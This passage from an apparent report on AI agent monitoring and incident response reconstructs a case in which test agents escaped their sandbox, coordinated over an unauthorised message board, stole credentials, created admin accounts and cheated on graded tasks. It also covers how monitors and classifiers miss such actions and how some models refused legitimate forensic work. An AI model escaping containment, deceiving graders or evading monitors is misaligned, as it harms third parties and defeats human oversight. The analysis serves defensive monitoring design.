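| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |

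When the EU published the code in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta still has the general duty under the Act.

These deadlines limit how long a developer can take to notify the authorities, not how long it can take to contain an incident. A developer that discovered a reportable incident and let the agent run for another week could still meet California's 15-day deadline, though it might break other laws. The deadlines don't reward fast detection either, because they run from when the developer learns of the incident. If an incident happens in January and the developer discovers it in August, a report filed within days of the discovery is on time.

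Developers would not have to report many harmful runs. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that erases a company's backups by mistake would normally fall outside this definition.

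California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers don't have to state in it how many minutes the response takes. A monitor's designer can use the legal reporting deadlines to plan who writes the report and what evidence to preserve, but has to work out the response time from the warning window.

### Targets and measured performance

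The measured column uses the companies' own figures. Each of its two response times comes from a single incident, and OpenAI's predates the company's new rules.

| Company and question | Rule or target | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: what it monitors | All workloads in which a model can use tools | 99.9% of internal coding traffic (March 2026) |
| OpenAI: alarm to notification | Within 30 minutes | No times published |
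| OpenAI: alarm to stop | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to the first stops (July 2026) |
| OpenAI: nobody answers | Automatic termination, still in development in August 2026 | None yet |
| Anthropic: what it monitors | Most internal use of frontier agents | From 0.02% to 100%, depending on the traffic (April 2026) |
| Anthropic: alarm to human review | No deadline in the April 2026 update | About 50 runs reviewed a week; no times published |
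| Anthropic: alarm to stop | In security evaluations and some training, the classifier blocks the action and ends the task at once | 90 minutes to contain the contractors' access, after about two weeks of exposure |
| Anthropic: nobody answers | The classifier needs no answer; no rule given for offline alarms | No figures published |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: offline monitoring | No published account known to GovAI | No published account known to GovAI |

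## A worked case: the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had received an alarm about the same kind of test, and a month before that, one of its teams had noticed worrying behaviour. These warnings gave OpenAI far more time than any response needs, but it continued the tests.

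The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet, but without some of its usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible (198 have never been solved by any model), and many agents looked for a way to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted each other through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

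All times below are in UTC. The times for events at OpenAI come from the company's technical report, which gives no clock time for some of the alerts.

### May and June: early warnings

The earliest clear sign came on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried and failed to get forbidden internet access. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. The first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data came at 04:38 on 11 July. If that is the harm to prevent, the warning window was 64 days, made up of about 18 days of detection delay and about 46 days of lead time.

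OpenAI does not say whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping the agents. The May signs came from other work, so few people would have used them to predict a break-in at another company. But the model behind most of the break-in was trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. Cutting off both in May might have kept the model from learning to use them.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

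The alert has no clock time, so its lead time was between 13 days 5 hours and 14 days 5 hours. Even the slowest review in the university study of security analysts took about five days, less than half that long.

The advice is easier to understand in a hacking test, where scanning a network can look like part of the task. The responders also seem to have missed a more serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the evening before. OpenAI reports finding signs of this access only on 5 July, nine days after it began. Still, OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so the message board alone showed that the test had gone beyond its limits. A rule to stop any run whose agents make unauthorised contact would have spared the on-call staff a difficult judgment. OpenAI is now drawing up triggers for escalation, including unauthorised contact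 between agents.

The attack came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, so stopping that one run would not have prevented the break-in. In those two weeks, OpenAI could have paused all ExploitGym runs and found out what the agents were doing, then kept the test off until it had fixed the problem.

### Early July: a stop that ended too soon

OpenAI did stop the tests once. Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity brought down the internal service, and the next day a monitoring system raised an alert. Responders found the unauthorised administrator access and opened a security incident at 19:50. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

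The technical work was quick, but it addressed a flaw in the software rather than the agents looking for such flaws. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at this point that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders on 27 June had already found it, but their finding had apparently not reached those leaders.

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and had a new message board by 16:01. Resuming the tests was OpenAI's last known decision about them before the break-in, and it came three to four days before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data.

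A cautious restart would have begun with a small batch of agents and an alarm on any outside connection. Since the agents got out within a day, a trial of a few days might well have exposed the problem. But a small trial could also have missed the problem, because fewer agents make fewer attempts, and OpenAI's full test involved tens of thousands of them.

OpenAI lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July. As far as is known, nobody at the company had an alert to act on while its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

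### 9 to 13 July: the break-in as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the break-in, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily counts below are from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the times combine both companies' accounts.

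| Day | Actions | Share | Progress of the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Preparation on outside systems |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | First data disclosed at 04:38, first commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07, administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Agents collect more credentials and copy private data |
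| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Agents download source code at 00:50; last action at 14:14, after Hugging Face cuts network access |

The number of actions is a poor guide to the harm. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The agents downloaded the source code on the day with the fewest actions, so an alarm based only on volume would have been strongest on Saturday and much weaker by the time of the download.

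The agents accessed customer content in five datasets, apparently connected to the tests they were trying to cheat on. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this was not the full extent of the break-in, because the agents also got into an internal database, production clusters and source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it shipped.

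In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says that its AI system for sorting security signals flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. According to the noze account, the problem was a lack of correlation between alerts. Waizel (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident*, writes that the system did connect the signals but rated the result as too minor and was too slow to call in the on-call staff. Waizel's version fits the company's disclosure better, and both accounts agree that the severity rating was too low.

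The early signs were also weak. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, explains on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to connect thousands of weak signals while the agents kept trying new routes. Reviewing the actions one by one was impractical. Even after Hugging Face had grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, one person spending ten minutes on each cluster would have needed more than 1,000 hours.

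Some events were probably clearer warnings. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. Such refusals should be rare in ordinary work, so a company could page someone after even a handful.

The best public figure for Hugging Face's response time comes second-hand from Tom's Hardware, which says The Wall Street Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Counting back 48 hours from the last action puts detection at about 14:14 on Saturday, nearly ten hours after the first disclosure. If "two days" meant 36 hours, detection came at 02:14 on Sunday, still more than 22 hours before the agents downloaded the source code. On either reading, Hugging Face detected the attack early enough to protect the code but responded too slowly.

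The weekend may have contributed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

To contain the break-in, Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the exposed credentials. Lee writes that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, because leftover test code looked just like real malware. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Replacing only those would have left the rest usable.

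The investigators also had trouble with their first choice of AI models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines, and reports finishing in hours work that would usually take days. Nobody has published how much time the investigators lost to the refusals. A team that plans to use a model for triage should test it on real attack logs beforehand.

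### 16 to 29 July: how OpenAI found out and stopped the tests

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives 16 July for this contact, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) By then OpenAI knew that agents in its hacking tests had compromised an internal service. If someone had checked on 17 July whether those tests were sending traffic to Hugging Face, OpenAI could have stopped them at least a day and a half before the next serious harm.

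That harm came on Sunday 19 July, this time inside OpenAI.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity linked to the internal service | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container | 3 hours 56 minutes |
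| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its ExploitGym task | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

For the 956 secrets, the lead time was 2 hours 40 minutes and the response time was at least 5 hours 34 minutes, so the response came at least 2 hours 54 minutes too late. The secrets included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow response can also put the monitor and its later alarms at risk.

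OpenAI has not published when someone opened the alert, when they connected it to ExploitGym or when they decided to stop the runs. The alert came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and OpenAI began stopping runs at 10:37 a.m. These times are consistent with a delay in noticing the alert, but staff elsewhere may have been on call. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends. If alerts were spread evenly over the week, all three would fall on weekends only about 2% of the time, but OpenAI may have run more tests on weekends.

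On 20 July, OpenAI's responders reported stolen credentials to Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of them. OpenAI then realised that it had found the source of the break-in. That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the break-in. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found another version from the same family that had been getting little traffic, and shut it down. A company can stop a model family much faster if it already has a complete list of where each version is running.

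### Would the 30-minute rules have been fast enough?

OpenAI's later rules allow up to 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for review, so up to an hour can pass between an alarm and the order to pause. The table assumes the full hour for each of the three alerts. This is only a calculation and does not test the rules.

| Alarm | Latest order to pause | Harm to prevent | Time left to carry out the pause |
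|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, time unknown | An hour after the alarm | Hugging Face data disclosed, 04:38 on 11 July | About 13 to 14 days |
| 5 July, counted from 19:50 | 20:50 | The same | 5 days 8 hours |
| 19 July, 12:03 | 13:03 | Secrets read, 14:43 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

On these figures, the rules would have been fast enough each time. The tightest case was 19 July, when the responders would have had an hour and 40 minutes to halt the right runs. At 12:03 they did not yet know that ExploitGym was involved, so to meet the deadline they would have had to find that out sooner or pause every high-risk test until they did.

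The rules also might not have covered the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI describes the rules as part of the response to its chain-of-thought monitors, but those alerts came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool. Unless the same deadlines apply to that tool's alerts, a similar alert could still wait hours for a response.

On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real and then decided it could continue. Under the new rules, activity can continue only if the alarm is false. This would have led to a pause, unless staff had called the alarm false because they considered network scanning normal in a hacking test.

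A pause in June would have helped only if it had lasted. OpenAI took the faulty service offline within hours on 5 July, close to what the rules require, but agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. The 30-minute deadlines do not cover the decision to resume.

The same deadlines would have helped Hugging Face. If it had detected the attack at 14:14 on Saturday, a one-hour response would have ended at 15:14, before the agents ran their first command on its machines at 16:07. Detection at 02:14 on Sunday would have been too late to prevent the administrator access but early enough to save the source code.

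### OpenAI's claim about earlier detection

OpenAI writes that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the break-in, which means before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had been reaching the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, so the claim would hold even if the monitor had taken 52 hours to detect them. A day's warning would have been ample under the 30-minute rules.

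The claim is plausible, partly because the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the system that graded them. But OpenAI does not describe how it tested the monitor or give a false alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm the claim either, since they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking it was outside the scope of their work.

Tests on past incidents tend to overstate how well a monitor works because its developers already know what to look for. OpenAI says hindsight has made its reviews of old runs better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If OpenAI also used that knowledge to improve the monitor, catching this incident is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one.

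The false alarm rate matters especially in a hacking test, where harmless runs are full of suspicious commands. Suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 200 false alarms would need 33 hours, so the day's warning could run out before anyone reached the real alarm. In OpenAI's trial of its auto-review system, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But those runs came from the incident, so the trial doesn't show how often the system would interrupt harmless runs either.

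A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first, then replay every run from those weeks in order, including the harmless ones. OpenAI could then publish when the monitor would have first paged someone and how many other pages it would have sent that day. Using an incident that the developers had not studied would be even better.

Even a successful test would not show how staff would have responded to the page. The alert of 27 June gave them about two weeks' warning, but the run continued.

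### Which link failed

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign and failing to act on one need different remedies, so the table separates failures of detection (no alarm), interpretation (people or software misjudged the signs), authority (nobody was able or willing to order a stop) and execution (the stop was slow or incomplete).

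| Point | Link that failed | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, OpenAI | Interpretation or authority | Weak, since OpenAI does not say what the team did with its observation |
| 27 June, OpenAI | Interpretation, perhaps also authority | Strong that staff misjudged the risk; unclear who could have ordered a stop |
| 7 July, OpenAI | Interpretation | Strong, since leaders did not understand the message board when the tests resumed |
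| 8 to 13 July, OpenAI | Detection | Fairly strong, since OpenAI lists no alert |
| 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face | Interpretation | Fairly strong on the low severity rating; no public times for the decision or the stop |
| 17 July, OpenAI | Interpretation | Moderate, since the link is much easier to see in hindsight |
| 19 July, OpenAI | Probably interpretation | Weak, because only the alert and the first stops have published times |
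| 20 to 29 July, OpenAI | Execution | Moderate, since some of the delay may have been in deciding |

Detection was the main failure only from 8 to 13 July, when a better monitor would have helped. At most other points, somebody already had a warning sign but misjudged it. This is a reason for designers to agree in advance which signs require a pause, and to send the findings from each alarm to whoever decides whether to restart.

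Authority is the hardest link to judge from outside. Someone who doubts they are allowed to halt an expensive test can easily report that no halt is needed, and the record will then show that they misread the evidence. OpenAI's plan to spell out who may pause a test suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

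## Where to place the monitor: before each action, during the run or after it

A monitor can check each action before it runs, follow the agent while it works, or review the record after the run ends. An immediately irreversible action, such as deleting a database with no backup, needs a check beforehand because a later alarm would come too late. For harms that build up over many steps, a monitor that runs alongside the agent and can pause it is often fast enough. Review after the run takes the fewest resources and works well for code, as long as nobody uses it before the review.

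| Placement | Delay for the agent | Computing cost | Time available to respond | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The length of the check, for every action checked | At least one model call per checked action | As long as needed, because the action waits | Deletions, payments, messages, leaked credentials |
| During the run | None until a pause | Rises with how often the monitor reads the record | Whatever is left of the warning window | Intrusions, large data transfers, slow bulk deletions |
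| After the run | None | One reading of the record | Only as long as someone can still reverse or hold back the result | Flaws in unreleased code, edits with a version history |

### Checking an action before it runs

When the agent's model outputs a command, the program that runs the agent holds it and sends it to the monitor with some context. The monitor allows the command, blocks it or passes it to a person. If the monitor blocks it, the agent usually gets the reason and can try something else.

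The agent waits during each check, so the total delay is the number of checks times the length of each. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 needed a check. If each check took five seconds, the agent would wait an hour. At the average pace in *TraceLab*, 10,000 actions take about 64 hours, so the checks would slow the agent by less than 2%. Checking all 10,000 actions would add almost 14 hours. If a person did the 720 checks instead, at a minute each, the agent would wait 12 hours.

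### Auto mode and auto-review

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review are checks of this kind that use a second AI model in place of the user.

Auto mode first sorts actions by simple rules. File reads and searches run unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review the edits through version control. Unless a narrow rule already allows them, shell commands, web requests and launches of further agents go to the classifier, which has a quick first check and a slower second one.

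The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves the results out so that instructions planted on a web page cannot reach the classifier. Without the results, however, the classifier may lack context. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off logging and searching for credentials. The classifier also considers whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

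Codex starts from a sandbox that limits which files and network connections the agent can use. Actions the sandbox allows run without review. When the agent needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as editing a file elsewhere or contacting a blocked website, a second agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

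| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Misses when the agent oversteps | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Misses in other tests | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic cases with planted instructions |
| When it steps in after repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

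These rates don't show which check is better, because the test cases differ. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made a closer comparison of both products in July 2026. It planted malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But most of that difference came from the models. With the checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, whereas auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version.

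An outside stress test gave much worse results for auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how many objects a command could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The scenarios were unusually demanding for the check, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

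The same figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because they were of a type that auto mode allows without checking. The classifier examined the other 64 and allowed them. Even a perfect classifier would have left almost half of the misses, so a designer has to test the rules that decide which actions reach the classifier as well as the classifier itself. For example, an edit inside a project folder is reversible only if the version history contains the earlier file.

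### Monitoring during the run

A monitor can also check the agent's actions during the run without delaying them. The agent's program sends each action and its result to the monitor, which reads them in batches. If the monitor finds signs of harm, it signals the program to pause the agent, and a person decides whether to resume.

The detection delay depends on how often the monitor reads. If it reads once a minute and each reading takes ten seconds, up to 70 seconds can pass between a sign of harm and the alarm. At the median pace in *TraceLab*, the agent takes 14 steps in that time. That delay is far too long to prevent the PocketOS deletion, but 14 steps are only a small part of a 500-step intrusion. A monitor that can forecast the agent's later steps might gain more time.

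Checking more often takes more compute if the monitor rereads the whole record each time. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to the record. A monitor that checks once at the end reads 100,000 tokens. If it checks after every ten steps, it reads 550,000 in total, and if it checks after every step, it reads about 5 million. Caching, which lets a model reuse its earlier processing of the same text, reduces the difference, as does sending only the newest part of the record with a short summary of the rest.

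Monitoring during the run can cover actions that a check before each action skips. Trębacz and colleagues point out that auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and recommend combining it with other methods, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning. A monitor that reads a longer stretch of the run can also connect actions that look harmless on their own, like the early probes at Hugging Face.

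### Reviewing the run afterwards

After-run review starts when the agent has finished. The monitor reads the complete record, flags anything suspicious and passes it to a person. It has the most evidence of the three placements, but on a long run the evidence may be hours old:

longest wait = time left in the run after the action + time allowed for the review

Suppose a company reviews every run within 30 minutes of its end, about as quickly as serious cases reached OpenAI's reviewers in March. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour run, the review may come almost six and a half hours later. If it does so halfway through, the review comes at most three and a half hours later.

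If deleted data stays recoverable for an hour and the response takes 15 minutes, the review is certain to be in time only for deletions in the last 15 minutes of the run. The company could instead review the record every hour while the agent works, again finishing each review within 30 minutes. The longest wait between a deletion and the end of its review would then be an hour and a half.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. If the engineer read them at 9 a.m., the agent's earliest work went unreviewed for 11 hours. This delay does no harm to the code, because a proposed change has no effect until someone merges it. But if the agent had also sent emails overnight, the review would have come too late to stop them.

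Automated code review adds little delay by comparison. Vaughan (2026) lists median times from half a minute for Gemini Code Assist to 17.7 minutes for Copilot. Human reviewers' time is scarcer. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team looks for the least human review that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. That target is sensible for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up soon, but riskier for a planted flaw, which may not cause an incident until weeks after the team has cut back its reviews.

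It is also only weak evidence that code is safe when an automated reviewer flags no problems. OpenAI's reviewer handles over 100,000 outside code changes a day. ZenML reports that OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms so that developers would keep trusting it, accepting that it would miss more problems.

### Designing for more lead time

If no monitor is fast enough, a designer can postpone the irreversible step or limit how much harm the agent can do before someone stops it. Both methods also hinder ordinary work.

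A deletion delay should be longer than the longest wait for a review plus the response time. For the six-hour run, with half an hour to respond, that is seven hours. Weekends require a longer delay. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay like Railway's ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The cost is mostly storage. A company that deletes 1% of its data a day and keeps deleted data for 30 days has to store about 30% more. It also keeps files longer after a customer has asked it to erase them.

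A staged release gives a change to a small group of users first. Suppose a flaw causes an error in one request in 1,000. If the first group makes 1,000 requests, the chance of at least one error is 63%, and with 3,000 requests it is 95%. So the first stage has to last until enough people have used the change, and this delay applies to urgent fixes too. The same method works for other bulk actions. An agent with 10,000 emails to send can send 20 and then wait for approval.

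A spending limit directly caps how much money an agent can waste. If an agent spends evenly under a limit of $200 an hour, and detection and response together take 30 minutes, it can waste about $100. Claude Code can cap the number of turns and the dollars spent in a run, according to *Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent*, but neither cap would stop an agent from deleting a database on its first turn.

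Limits on transfer speed help against data theft. At ten megabits per second instead of a gigabit, copying five gigabytes takes 67 minutes rather than 40 seconds. Legitimate transfers slow down just as much, so people who move large files will need exemptions. Limits on activity can also disrupt legitimate work. In *TraceLab*, about 1% of requests used more than 113 tool calls, so a cap at that level would interrupt them.

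Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked key is useful. If a key lasts 15 minutes and leaks at a random moment, an outsider has seven and a half minutes on average to use it. But the agent has to keep renewing its key, and if the service that issues keys goes down, every agent stops. A seven-hour run needs about 28 of these 15-minute keys. If one renewal in 1,000 fails and the program doesn't retry, nearly 3% of such runs will break off. Giving each agent its own key also helps, because a company can then cut off one agent without stopping the rest. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential until July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new workloads.

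An automatic pause allows time for a slow human review, and its main drawback is the delay from false alarms. If one run in 200 triggers a false alarm and the review takes 30 minutes, the average delay is nine seconds per run. If the alarm waits eight hours overnight, the average is still under two and a half minutes, but the person who needed the paused run by morning is delayed by the full eight hours. The program can avoid leaving work half done by pausing the agent between units of work, for instance after it has moved a complete customer record.

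### Will people switch the checks off?

A common objection to blocking checks is that they slow agents down until users turn them off, and many users do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. The researchers attribute this to frustration with constant permission requests.

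Running a coding agent without a sandbox or automatic review can leave users with no protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that Codex had unexpectedly deleted some users' files, mostly when full access was on and both the sandbox and auto-review were off. According to his statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the model tried to use the home directory setting to define a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

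Only irreversible actions need to wait for the monitor's check. In Anthropic's analysis of tool use, those were 0.8% of calls, or 80 in 10,000. At five seconds each, checking those 80 would take a monitor under seven minutes in total. A person taking ten minutes over each would need more than 13 hours.

This reply is largely right, but it assumes that the monitor can identify irreversible actions. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the command's target as well as its wording. Simple rules can clear file reads, but most commands that change anything need a quick check. If that check cannot determine whether an action is reversible, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible.

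False alarms also add up over a session. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of tool calls, about 10% of sessions with the median 25 calls will contain a false block. At the software company Gusto, roughly 10% of one team's sessions included a block. False alarms alone could produce that figure, though Vorwerck presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent is given the reason and looks for another approach.

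A light check may also protect better than a strict one whose prompts people stop reading. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This was not a randomized comparison, so some of the gap may reflect different kinds of work.

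Some users of auto mode still have a person review the riskiest actions. One Gusto engineer approves each call by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production.

A designer can make a few checks harder to turn off than the rest. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code still prompts the user before deletions that it recognises as targeting critical folders, even in the mode that bypasses other checks. Users can turn off that prompt too, but they have to do it separately.

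## How early current monitors can predict harm

A monitor that doesn't delay each action has to predict a fast harm before the agent proposes the action that causes it. The monitors that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 typically predicted harm only a few steps ahead, which for a coding agent means seconds. That is enough time for a program to pause the agent but far too little for a person to review the alarm first. The longest warnings either came from monitors that also raised a false alarm on every safe run or predicted task failure rather than harm.

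Monitors can predict harm because many harmful actions need preparation. An agent that emails customer data to a stranger has to read the data first. Some monitors look for such preparation in the record of a run, and others calculate how often the agent's current situation has led to harm in past runs. A monitor can also look for a mistake that will later make the run fail, or check the model's internal state for signs of what it is about to write.

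### StepSafe: learning when to step in

Gu and colleagues trained StepSafe to judge each action before it runs and answer "continue", "ask" or "stop". "Ask" pauses the task for a clarifying question. In training, the score for each answer depends on where the agent is between the first sign and the last preventable step.

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign, or any step of a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
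| From the first sign until the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the violation, if the harm is still preventable afterwards | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The monitor judges the same recorded step several times, and the training method compares those answers only with one another. If the method scored whole runs instead, a correct "continue" at step 2 would lose credit if the monitor later missed the harm at step 9. StepSafe comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B). To test the stage-dependent score on its own, the researchers trained a 4B monitor without StepSafe's other training steps. This monitor failed to catch 26.4% of harmful runs in time, only a modest improvement over the 27.8% it missed when trained with a simple right-or-wrong score.

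StepSafe also learns from its own false alarms. It writes rules for when a suspicious-looking action is harmless, and training keeps a rule only if it marks as harmless at least half of the false alarms it was tested on and none of the matching violations. With these rules and similar feedback on real violations, the 4B version raised alarms two or more steps ahead in 19.5% of harmful runs, down from 22.8%, and flagged slightly fewer safe runs.

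The test covers 4,033 recorded runs from five collections. In the table, a harmful run counts as missed if the monitor raises no alarm by the last preventable step.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed or caught too late | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe, 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
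| StepSafe, 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 75.6% | 48.7% |

ShieldAgent misses the least harm, but it does so by interrupting about two-thirds of safe runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, is more usable for most purposes, although it misses almost four times as much harm and would still interrupt 175 of every 1,000 safe runs.

For 12 of the 14 monitors tested, the share of harmful runs detected in time was at most 2.3 percentage points lower than the share detected at all. Qwen3Guard was the main exception, flagging 43.7% of harmful runs but only 24.4% in time. The runs were short, with few actions before the harm, so longer runs could give a different result.

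Gu and colleagues also measured when each monitor first intervened, using 1,260 harmful runs in which the agent took at least one action before the harmful one. The 8B version of StepSafe first intervened at the harm step in 29.3% of these runs, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed 10.9%. The 10.9% is lower than the 21.7% in the table because it covers only three of the collections and leaves out runs whose first action was the harmful one. The 4B version gave two or more steps' notice in only about a fifth of harmful runs.

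GPT-5.6 Luna made the step labels by reading each complete run and marking the points, and a second model checked them. No person labelled any steps. Other GPT-5.6 models may have a small advantage because they could judge steps the way Luna does. The effect on the ranking is probably slight, since the monitors rank in almost the same order when scored on the collections' original labels, which mark only whole runs as safe or unsafe.

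### SafetyDrift: forecasting from the agent's current state

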